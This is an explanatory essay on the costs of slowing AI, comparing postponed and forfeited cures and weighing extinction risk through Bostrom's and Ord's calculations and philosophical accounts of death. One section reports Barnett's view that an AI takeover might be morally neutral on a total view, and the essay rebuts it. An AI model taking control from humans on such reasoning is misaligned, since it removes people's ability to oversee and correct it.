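# What slowing AI costs humanity, and what it costs the people who die before the benefits arrive

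## What is the difference between postponing a benefit and forfeiting it?

A benefit is *postponed* when the same beneficiary gets it later, and *forfeited* when a particular person never gets it because they die before it arrives. Some of the people who build advanced AI expect it to speed up medical research so much that most diseases become curable and people live far longer. Many of them, and many of their critics, also think that AI more capable than any human could escape human control and kill everyone, and some want governments to slow its development for that reason. A slowdown would delay whatever cures AI brings. For humanity as a whole that delay would be a postponement, but anyone who died during the extra wait would forfeit the cures.

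### Ten people and a late cure

Ten people have the same slowly fatal illness. Researchers are on course to finish a cure in year 5, but a setback delays it until year 7. One of the ten dies in year 6, and the other nine take the cure and recover.

The group got its cure two years late, and so did each of the nine survivors. They were each ill for two more years, eighteen person-years in total, and then received the same cure they would have received anyway. The tenth person died in year 6 and never received it, so "two years late" doesn't describe their loss. If the cure, taken in year 5, would have kept them alive until year 35, the setback took twenty-nine years of life from them and made their last year a sick one instead of a healthy one. Had it lasted only six months, they would have lost six months of health, like everyone else. Had it lasted ten years, they would have lost no more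 than they did, because they would still have died in year 6, while the others would have kept losing years of health.

T is the date a benefit would arrive without a delay, d is the length of the delay, and D is the date a given person would die if the benefit never came.

- If D is earlier than T, the person dies without the benefit on either schedule, and the delay costs them nothing.
- If D falls between T and T + d, the person forfeits the benefit.
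- If D is later than T + d, the delay only postpones the benefit, by at most d.

In the worked case, T is 5, d is 2, and the tenth person's D is 6. The rule assumes that the benefit reaches everybody on the same day, which never happens with real medicines. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same simplification by treating the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a single launch, though he grants that the real process may be gradual.

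About 170,000 people die every day (the figure Bostrom uses), or about 60 million a year. These figures include all deaths, even those from car crashes and wars, so they are not estimates of how many deaths AI would prevent. Cancer, the disease that AI executives mention most, kills more than 188,000 people a week, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. That is about one death in six.

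If AI would bring cures in 2035, people who die today would miss them even without a slowdown, although those who argue for speed often cite today's deaths. If a slowdown delays the cures to 2036, the people who forfeit them are those who die in the year between. At present death rates, that would be at most about 60 million of roughly eight billion people, or fewer than one in a hundred, and most of them would be old or gravely ill. People who live to 2036 would get the same cures a year later.

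### What a claim of forfeiture assumes

To say that slowing AI would take a cure from a particular person is to assume three things:

1. AI would bring the cure.
2. Slowing AI would delay it.
3. The person would have lived to receive it.

One example of such a loss comes from ordinary medicine. Riccardo Amodei, the father of Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, died of a rare illness in 2006. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that the cure rate for that illness rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Dario Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology that whoever found the treatment saved many people "but could have saved even more."

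Even here, we can only say that a given patient would probably have lived. Of a hundred patients, fifty died under the old treatment and about five would have died under the new one. If the new treatment also saves everyone the old one saved, then about 45 of the fifty who died would have lived had it come in time. Doctors could not have identified those 45, so a patient who died in 2006 had about a 90% chance of being among them.

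The assumptions are harder to defend for AI because the cures do not exist yet. Transformer reported in August 2026 that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market, and gave reasons to expect cures to come slowly. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, worked so well because biologists had already built a large, clean archive of known structures, and nothing similar exists for cancer. A biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. A trial that tests whether patients stay in remission for five years takes at least five years. Enthusiasts reply that superintelligent systems would design better experiments and need fewer of them. That may be right, but it doesn't explain where the missing measurements would come from.

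Such doubts are more about when AI will bring cures than whether it will. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease. If Kelsic is right and the cures arrive in 2050 instead of 2035, about as many people would still die during the extra year that a one-year slowdown adds, though they would be different people.

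Whether slowing AI would delay cures, and by how much, depends on which steps of the research must wait for others. If a trial can't start until AI has found the drug, taking a year longer to find it delays the cure by a year. If the slow part is gathering data from living patients, and hospitals can continue that during a pause, the delay is shorter than the pause. The effect also depends on what the slowdown covers, since a halt to developing more capable general systems need not affect a specialised tool like AlphaFold.

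To receive the cure, a person must live until superintelligence is launched, survive the launch, and be able to get the treatment. Launching early can therefore forfeit benefits, as delay can. If superintelligence kills everyone, all living people lose both the new benefits and the years they already had ahead of them.

### Whose loss counts

People can agree on every fact about the ten patients and still disagree about how bad the delay was, because they disagree about what makes one outcome better than another.

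On the *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person, and it does not matter who enjoys the good. Suppose a woman has a temporary infection that would harm any child she conceived this month. If she waits until it clears, she will have a healthier child. That will be a different child from the one she would have conceived this month, so waiting makes no child better off, but on the impersonal view it is still better.

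The *total view* is a version of the impersonal view in which the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, added up over everyone who ever lives. Ten people who each live eighty good years have 800 good years in total, and twenty people who each live fifty have 1,000. If the years are equally good, the total view ranks the twenty shorter lives higher.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and creating a happy person does not by itself make things better. On this view, parents who refuse treatment for their sick daughter deprive her, but a couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody, however happy the child would have been.

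Suppose the setback in the worked case also happens to lead to the birth of a baby who would otherwise never have existed, and whose life contains as much wellbeing as the tenth patient lost. On the total view, the baby's life makes up for the patient's death, but on a person-affecting view it does not, because the patient is worse off, whereas nobody would have been worse off had the baby never existed.

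### How the argument developed

The argument that delay causes deaths entered this debate as a qualification to an argument for caution. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) mainly discussed the total view, and held that its adherents should put safety far ahead of speed, because a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay. In the last section, he turned to utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. They need humankind to survive, but they also need the people now alive to survive until the new technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that they should therefore emphasise speed, and weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe destroys the species.

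That conclusion depended on some people now alive having a real chance of living to see the benefits. Without that chance, extinction would take about forty years of life from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and there would be no easy answer about which to put first. In 2003 the chance seemed small, though the benefits would be very large, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put it below about 1%, given how badly people forecast technology.

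Bostrom returned to the subject in 2005 with "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a story about ageing that doesn't involve AI. A dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. People come to accept the tribute as natural and build an efficient railway to deliver the victims. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king grieves that they could have done it years earlier and spared millions. The fable illustrates forfeiture vividly, but the missile endangers only the dragon, so the story leaves out the risk that a new technology destroys the people it was meant to save.

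The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this thought to AI in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom an unbuilt AI would have saved is a form of murder. Murder is a much stronger charge than forfeiture. The setback did not cause the illness that killed the tenth patient. If somebody had caused the setback on purpose, most people would want to know why before they called it wrong, and a well-founded fear that the hurried cure would kill all ten patients would be a good reason.

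Bostrom's 2026 paper, by contrast, focuses on the danger of the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal to humanity. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest will follow within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will kill them anyway. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, so the result doesn't settle what humanity should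 do all things considered.

### Promises and proposals in 2026

Company heads now tell the public to expect what was a long shot in 2003. In August 2026 Dario Amodei wrote on X that it would become possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) reported the forecast and one user's reply that there had been no cures so far. By November his forecast was firmer. He said in a video clip, transcribed in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei also made the case about cancer to investors ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, and that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and a number of doctors called the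 timeline impossible.

The two forecasts describe different dates. A disease can become curable in a laboratory years before it disappears, and whether a patient forfeits the cure depends on when the treatment reaches them. Other company heads have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within the next decade or so, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI can "maybe" work out how to cure cancer.

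All of these executives have something to sell, and Amodei has conceded that the record is weak. In a post on 15 August, partly reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". There are some results. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. This finding is early and a long way from a treatment.

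Proposals for slowing AI imply very different lengths of delay. Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Bostrom, however, reads them as wanting superintelligence built eventually, after a very long wait. If AI would otherwise have brought the cures within present lifetimes, and nothing else did, a ban that outlasted everyone now alive would make all of them forfeit the cures rather than get them later.

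Under milder measures, most people alive today would get the benefits of AI later rather than lose them. About 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes an August post in which Amodei noted that Anthropic has favoured policies that slow down the leading AI companies. Amodei sees no conflict between such policies and the promise of cures, and told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

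Some people who stand to lose from a delay would accept it. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if the wait allows a more careful approach to AI. A delay would probably only postpone the benefit for her, though there is a smaller chance she would forfeit it. Someone already dying of breast cancer would probably forfeit it, and Pierson cannot consent to the delay on their behalf.

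## What does a delay cost humanity as a whole?

On the total view, delaying superintelligence by a year would lose a huge number of potential lives, but only a tiny share of all the lives that may lie ahead. Both points come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which considers delays to technology in general and measures the loss by the largest benefit he could foresee, the settlement of other stars. His figures apply to AI only if that settlement depends on AI, so that slowing AI would delay it.

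### Potential lives lost per second

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around an average star, or 10²³ people at once. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives.

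This is his cautious figure, because it assumes everyone has a biological body. Computers could run far more minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumes 10¹⁷ per second is enough to simulate a human brain. One star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. Dividing by the seconds in a century again gives about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

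This calculation counts lives that would have begun if the settlers had set out sooner, not deaths. On a person-affecting view, the absence of those lives is no loss. Those who do count it as a loss need not hold a narrow utilitarian idea of happiness. Bostrom points out that the good could be friendship, knowledge or beauty, as long as it adds up across people and has the same value whenever it occurs.

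### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom concluded that avoiding an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) matters more than hurrying, even though these numbers, taken alone, seem to favor the greatest possible speed. Such a catastrophe would eliminate the entire future that makes each second of delay so great a loss.

On the cautious estimate, each year of delay loses 10²¹ potential lives. If the settled supercluster lasts for a billion years, it supports 10³⁰ lives in all. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point therefore adds 10²⁸ lives in expectation, as many as ten million years of delay would lose.

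The number of stars cancels out of the comparison. If the future lasts L years at a roughly steady level, a year's delay loses 1/L of its value, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least L/100 years of delay. If L is a billion, that is at least ten million years. Bostrom says "over" ten million because survival is not otherwise certain. If humanity's chance is 80%, raising it to 81% increases the expected value of the future by one part in eighty, and the break-even delay is a little over twelve million years. A one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in a billion.

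Waiting is worth less if humanity's future is shorter. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth ten thousand years of delay. If it has ten thousand years, the same reduction is worth a century. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe per century gives an expected future of ten thousand years. Someone who expects that much risk has far less reason to wait than an optimist does, though a one-point reduction would still justify a pause of several decades.

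### Whether the end date moves

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so starting later leaves less time to benefit. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what a delay costs with and without that assumption.

The value humanity produces per year can be plotted as a curve over time, from today's level, v_now, to a final level, v_end, when humanity ends. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. A delay of d years shifts the whole curve to the right, and Ord fills the gap at the start with d more years at today's level.

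If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, the last stretch of the curve slides past the end and disappears. Humanity gains a strip d wide and v_now high, and loses a strip d wide and about v_end high:

change in total value ≈ (v_now − v_end) × d

If the end date moves with everything else, nothing drops off. All the same years still happen, later, with d more years in front of them:

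change in total value ≈ v_now × d

Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will produce 1,000 a year just before it ends. If the date of the end is fixed, delaying progress by a year loses 999 units. If the delay also pushes the end back a year, humanity gains 1 unit. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord compares speeding up progress when the end moves with it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

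Asteroids and supervolcanoes would strike at the same time whatever stage humanity had reached. The timing of nuclear war, resource exhaustion or a slow decay into bureaucracy is more likely to depend on how far civilisation has advanced. Ord's plainest example of an end that depends on progress is an invention that always kills its inventors soon after they discover it. If superintelligence is that invention, delaying it by a year would give the whole species another year. Ord does not judge which kind of ending is more likely, and complains that people who praise progress rarely raise the issue.

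Neither formula depends on how long the future lasts. Even with a fixed end, humanity loses 999 units from a year's delay whether it has a million years left or a billion, whereas the value of avoiding extinction grows with each additional year. If the future lasts a million years, most of them near the final level, it is worth about a billion units. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth ten million units, about ten thousand times the loss from the delay.

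### Waiting in a dangerous world

A year's delay also exposes humanity to another year of today's dangers. Ord notes that speeding up progress could be good even when it brings humanity's end forward, if it lets humanity avoid the risks of the years it skips. Suppose nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance each year of ending civilisation for good, and a successful AI launch would remove that danger. Waiting a year would then reduce the expected value of the future by one ten-thousandth, which is a hundred thousand times the one-billionth lost through lateness alone.

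On the total view, the most serious argument against waiting is probably that it delays protection from other dangers. Bostrom expects well-behaved superintelligence to help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He summarises a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the background risk from such dangers against the risk of the launch itself. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. If the background risk is one in ten thousand a year and a launch has an 80% chance of being safe, another year of work is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 80.008%. A research programme that is making progress should easily achieve that, but a pause in which nobody does useful safety work would not.

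### Galaxies slipping out of reach

A delay also reduces how much of the universe humanity could reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, and it carries distant galaxies away so fast that a ship or signal sent too late will never catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of something travelling at the speed of light, and that about three of them pass out of reach every year. That is thousands of stars a second, but only about one part in five billion of the reachable total each year.

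| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

The proportions hardly change for ships travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and the analysis would need redoing if the universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

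Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". The comparison also holds in absolute numbers. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, while extinction would forfeit all 20 billion, so cutting the probability of extinction by one in five billion would save about as many in expectation (four) as avoiding the delay. A one in five billion improvement in the ships' speed, or in what people do when they arrive, would have about the same effect.

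This loss also applies when the end date moves, because galaxies keep receding and a later civilisation can reach slightly fewer of them. If the value of the future grows with the number of galaxies people settle, and is more than five billion times the value of the present year, losing those galaxies outweighs gaining an extra year at today's level, and delay is slightly harmful overall.

### If later benefits count for less

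All of this assumes that a good year in the distant future is worth as much as a good year now. Economists often discount later benefits, and discounting them here greatly changes the answer.

If launch begins a steady stream of value that continues indefinitely, a discount rate of 1% a year makes the whole stream worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years of it. A one-year delay then reduces the total by about 1%, so one percentage point of survival is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. At 3%, it is worth about four months. Bostrom held that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be about 0.01% or lower for one percentage point to justify even a century's delay.

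A pound next year is worth less than a pound today because its owner could have invested it and because people may be richer by then, but these reasons for discounting don't apply to Ord's calculation, which adds up wellbeing, not money. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit is a good reason to expect less from the future, but it belongs in the estimate of how long the future will last. The remaining reason is pure impatience, a preference for good things to happen sooner simply because it is sooner. Ord cites evidence that people show little such preference about benefits to others, and most moral philosophers reject it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life five hundred years from now would count for less than a hundredth of the same life today. Discounting can make delay look worse, but it does so by counting future people for less than present people, and that needs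 a better justification than the fact that they live later.

### The people who die during the wait

On the total view, the years lost by people who die before the benefits arrive go into the same sum as everyone else's. Bostrom assumes that, after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, a person can expect to live roughly 1,400 more years. About 60 million people die each year. If all of them would otherwise have had those years, a one-year delay deprives them of 60 million × 1,400, or about 8 × 10¹⁰, life-years, which is about ten times what all of humanity lives in a year.

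The loss from a delay is still small compared with the possible future. If people never leave Earth, and ten billion of them live here at any one time for the billion years or so that the planet stays habitable, they will live 10¹⁹ life-years in total. A one-year delay would then make up for the lives lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about one in 120 million. If biological people instead filled Bostrom's supercluster, a reduction of one in 10²¹ would be enough. On the total view, the true loss may be even smaller, because if space or resources limit the population, other people may live the years that the dead would have had.

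### Would an AI civilisation make up the loss?

So far this section has treated an AI catastrophe as the loss of everything. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this assumption is the weak point in what he regards as the standard case for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to build anything, but AIs that seized control would survive and might settle the galaxies themselves. If they are conscious, or have preferences that matter morally, then on the total view their lives count as much as human lives, and preferring human successors is only loyalty to a species. Barnett observes that every generation dies and hands the world to new people, and he doubts that handing it to AIs must be much worse. He still thinks an AI takeover would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

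In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett concluded that work to make AIs share human preferences is "plausibly approximately neutral" in value from a total utilitarian perspective.

How much this matters to delay depends on the ratio, a, of the value of an AI-run future to that of a human-run one. Preventing a takeover saves only a share 1 − a of the human-run future's value. If a is one half, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth five million years of delay instead of ten million. If a is 0.99, it is worth a hundred thousand years. Showing that AI successors would have some value, or even a great deal, therefore does not defeat the case for caution. Barnett needs, and makes, the stronger claim that nobody can tell whether a is above or below 1. He argues that AIs might be more or less conscious than people, and might care more or less about wellbeing.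 If the best estimate of a were exactly 1, preventing takeover would be worth nothing on the total view, and even the small loss from delay would be a reason not to delay.

Several replies give reasons to think that a is probably below 1. One, posted under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is that the vast majority of value will come from agents who are trying to create it, and very little from economic activity as a by-product. If so, a universe full of busy, conscious machines would fall far short of its potential unless whoever controlled it wanted it to be good. Another is that an AI's willingness to take the world by force is evidence against its having good values. Barnett accepts that people who became richer and wiser might do better than people today, but points out that AIs might reflect and improve too.

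Some critics answer that they care about human values and don't want to be neutral between species. That is a good reason to fear AI takeover, but by giving it they concede Barnett's point that the usual case for delay rests on something other than impartial concern for wellbeing.

The better reply to Barnett is that delay keeps options open. People who stay in control can still hand it over later if they find that AIs are conscious and would make good use of the galaxies, but if AIs take control and turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to take it back. Barnett worries that delay would entrench human control even if AIs would do more good with it, and he is right that people may never hand anything over. But not knowing which future is better is a reason to find out before doing something irreversible, and on the total view, taking a few decades to do so would lose very little value.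 His objection does defeat the comparison with an asteroid, but it would defeat the case for delay only if there were good reason to think that waiting could teach us nothing about which future is better.

### Do huge numbers erase the living?

Barnett also objects to the arithmetic itself. Weighing 10²³ possible people against the eight billion who exist makes the existing people count for almost nothing. He finds any moral theory with that result ghastly, and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

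One of his own examples shows how much the answer depends on whether future people count. In it, a ten-year pause would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, that is far more than the roughly 80 million deaths, 1% of everyone alive, that the lower risk would avert in expectation, so the pause looks disastrous for people alive today. But when future people are included, the pause saves about a hundred thousand times as many life-years as it loses, even if humanity never leaves Earth.

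A defender of the total view can deny that it counts the living for less. Under Bostrom's definition, a theory of this kind does not reduce the weight of one person's welfare because many other people are also doing well. A lifeboat crew that can reach either one swimmer or fifty, and heads for the fifty, has not decided that the one is worth less. Barnett can reply that all fifty-one swimmers exist, whereas a person who is never born does not. That difference is real, and it moves the dispute from the size of the numbers to whether possible people have any claim at all, which person-affecting views deny. The sum also doesn't have to be the whole of morality. Ord says that his framework doesn't cover personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, and the living may have claims of that sort which no total can override.

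The very large numbers also make the total view hard to apply. If a one in 10²¹ change in risk is enough to outweigh millions of deaths, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on effects far too small to measure, and the direction of the change matters as much as its size. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. On the total view, a pause that raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, would be as bad as a delay of ten million years.

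## What does a person lose by dying before the benefits arrive?

Most philosophers who write about death think it is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. On this view, someone who dies shortly before AI makes lives much longer could lose centuries of good life. The loss is that large only if the longer life was a real prospect, and only if a person of 80 has a strong stake in what would happen to them at 900.

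### Why death is bad for the one who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. If he was right, dying a week before a cure arrives is no misfortune for the patient, even if their family grieves.

His argument depends on the assumption that people can suffer a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs. Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), tests this assumption with the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. The man's life's work collapses back home on Friday, and a shark kills him on Sunday, before the news reaches the island. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it is hard to believe that it would have been no misfortune at all if it had happened just after his death.

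In *Death*, Nagel (1970) explains how something can be bad for a person who never feels it. He imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, and a baby in the same state would not be unfortunate, but we pity him because of the person he was and the life he could be leading now. Nagel thinks death is bad in the same way, because of the good life it takes away. This view is called the *deprivation account*.

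The usual way to measure the loss is to compare two whole lives. In an example from *Severity and death*, someone who dies at 40 has had 100 units of wellbeing and would have had another 100 by living to 80, so they lose 100 units by dying. *Why Death Is Most in One's Self‐Interest, and Necessarily So* defends Epicurus, arguing that death prevents good things without making anyone lose them, since nothing can be better or worse for a person after death. But comparing whole lives requires only that the longer life would have been the better one to have, not that anything be better or worse for a dead person.

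### Was the longer life a real prospect?

If a successful launch gave everyone Bostrom's figure of 1,400 more expected years, an 80-year-old who died just before it would lose about as much as a 20-year-old who did. People usually think a death at 80 is less bad than a death at 20 because the older person had few years left, and rejuvenation would remove that reason.

McMahan argues that what a person loses by dying depends on the life they would in fact have had, not on any longer life we can imagine for them. He describes two men of about thirty, Joe and Schmoe, who are killed by the same bus. An autopsy shows that Joe had an undetected disease that would have killed him within two months, so Joe lost at most two months of life, while Schmoe lost several decades.

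McMahan does not apply this reasoning to every background threat. In another of his examples, a soldier named Ivan shoots a cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. Had Ivan missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer seconds later, but it would be absurd to say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan's solution is to ask what would have happened without the whole chain of causes that led to the death. For the officer, that chain includes the war, and without the war neither soldier would have been there to kill him, so he would probably have lived for decades. Joe, however, would still have had his disease if there had been no bus.

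On this method, a person who dies of extreme old age loses little, because if one organ had not failed, another soon would have. McMahan sets aside possible worlds in which ageing stops or reverses as too unlike ours, which was reasonable in 1988. But if a rejuvenation treatment arrived a year after an old man's fatal heart attack, and he would otherwise have lived that long, McMahan's method would imply that he lost centuries of life.

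Nobody knows when or whether such treatment will come. McMahan suggests weighting each lost good by how likely the person was to get it. A 5% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 70 years in expectation, far more than most 80-year-olds have left, while a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth 1.4 years.

Nagel is more willing to count remote possibilities. He agrees that Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, but denies that this makes Tolstoy's loss small. He says a person's future seems open-ended from the inside, however well they know the limits of the human body. He admits that some possibilities must be too remote for missing them to count as a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is no misfortune for a mole. As life extension came closer to existing, dying without it would become more like dying before a medicine arrived, and so more clearly a misfortune.

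A government deciding whether to slow AI needs a narrower comparison, between people's lives with and without the slowdown. McMahan's example is Mort, who dies at thirty of a haemorrhage brought on by cancer. His death is a tragedy compared with never having had cancer, but it may have been a mercy compared with surviving the haemorrhage and living a few more days in agony. The first comparison is the right one for deciding how much to pity Mort. His doctors needed the second, because they could have stopped the bleeding but could not have cured the cancer. Similarly, even if a patient lost a great deal by dying, the slowdown took nothing from her if slow clinical trials would have kept the cure from her anyway.

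This way of counting has an awkward result if the slowdown and a shortage of hospitals would each, alone, have delayed the cure past the patient's death. Removing only one would not have saved her, so neither by itself caused her any loss. McMahan accepts results of this kind and attributes the larger loss to the causes taken together. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) rejects them, using the case of a murderer who kills a man only hours before a group of hit men would have. It proposes that death harms people by destroying their basic powers of living, so nearly everyone who dies suffers about the same harm. Dying a week before the launch would then be a greater misfortune than dying in 1950, but not a greater harm.

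### How much of a distant future belongs to you?

Comparing whole lives also implies that the worst time to die is right after coming into existence, when the most life lies ahead. The Global Burden of Disease Study measures the harm done by diseases worldwide. McMahan notes in the *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death* that the study came to count a newborn's death as a much larger loss than a 20-year-old's. Many people find this ranking hard to believe.

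McMahan offers an alternative in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. He argues that the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely the person is now linked to the future self who will receive it. These links are mainly memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits, and they usually weaken with time. A newborn has almost no such links to the adult it would become, so it has only a weak interest in that adult's life.

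The same reasoning greatly reduces what an adult loses by missing a very long life. McMahan puts no number on how fast the links weaken, but suppose they lose 1% of their strength each year. With a constant mortality hazard, the weighted length of a life is 1 ÷ (yearly chance of death + yearly weakening):

- An ordinary future of 40 expected years counts as 1 ÷ (1/40 + 0.01), or about 29 years.
- A future of 1,400 expected years counts as 1 ÷ (1/1,400 + 0.01), or about 93 years.

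The person who misses life extension then loses the equivalent of about 65 years instead of 1,360. If the links weaken by 5% a year, the loss falls to about six years. A discount rate would reduce the total in the same way, but here later years count for less because the person's later self is more distant from their present self, not because of impatience.

McMahan's earlier paper contains a possible reply. I may have no direct concern for someone centuries from now with whom I share no memories, but I care about myself in ten years, and that later self will care about the decade after. If concern passes along this chain at nearly full strength, most of the 1,360 years still count toward the loss. McMahan says only that the chain gives an indirect reason to care, so it remains unclear how much those years count.

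### Limbo Man

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), the philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that death is bad for a reason besides the good life it takes away. She imagines Limbo Man, who can have only a fixed amount of conscious life but can choose how to spread it over time. Instead of living it all now and dying, he would rather spend a long time unconscious, then wake up and live the remainder, because his life would be over later. A review of her later book *Almost Over* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a version in which he chooses between dying a year from now and lying in a coma for a century, then waking for one last year.

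Limbo Man gets the same amount of good either way, because he has one more year of life in both cases and nothing pleasant or painful happens to him in the coma. If he only counted good years, he would have no reason to choose the coma. But he minds that everything will be over for him, and he wants to put that off as long as possible. Kamm uses "Alloverism" for the idea that death is bad partly because it means everything is over for the person who dies.

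Nagel had already considered freezing people, and thought it would be no misfortune for them if it did not shorten their conscious lives. He would see a century spent frozen as neutral, while Limbo Man would see it as an improvement. Neither would mind a delay in AI's arrival if he could safely sleep through it, which is why brain preservation matters to this debate.

The reviewer thinks Limbo Man is making a mistake. A last year among familiar people is better than one in a strange future. To remove that difference, the reviewer imagines that everything on Earth stops for a century and then carries on without anybody noticing. Limbo Man gets exactly the year he would have had, a hundred years later, and there seems to be no reason to want this.

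That is a strong objection to caring about the date of one's death for its own sake. It is weaker against the thought behind Limbo Man's choice, that having no future at all is bad in a way that no amount of past happiness makes up for. If that thought is right, life extension only postpones the harm. Someone who lives 1,400 years longer will also eventually have no future, and those who die before the launch reach that point sooner.

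### Would centuries of life stay worth having?

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example is a singer in a Janáček opera who takes an elixir that gives her three hundred more years. By the end she is so bored and detached that she refuses another dose. Williams thought this would happen to anyone. If a person's character stays the same, they eventually run out of experiences that can matter to someone with that character. If it changes enough for them to find new interests, it's unclear why the person they are now should want that future.

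According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that premature death is a misfortune, while Nagel held that death is always an evil because more life always makes more good things available.

McMahan gives a reason to doubt that change must disconnect people from their future. People often change on purpose, as when someone decides to become braver or learn a new profession. The earlier intention then connects the two stages of life, and a varied life can be more unified than an unchanging one. The singer's situation was also unusual, because she lived on while everybody around her aged and died. Bostrom imagines people keeping their friends and families, who would expect to live just as long.

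Even if Williams is right about eternity, the treatment would extend life without making it endless, and people could stop taking it. Someone who would tire of life after three hundred extra years still loses those years by dying before the launch. Williams's argument is a reason to reduce Bostrom's 1,400 years, perhaps by a lot, but not to ignore the loss.

### The old, the sick, the poor and the young

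A year's delay matters far more to people who are more likely to die during it. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying in the next year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance. If each would gain 1,400 years from the launch, the older person loses an expected 70 years by waiting and the younger person loses about one. If waiting a year cut the chance of a fatal launch by one percentage point, the 20-year-old should want to wait, but the 80-year-old should usually want to go ahead unless the launch was very likely to fail anyway.

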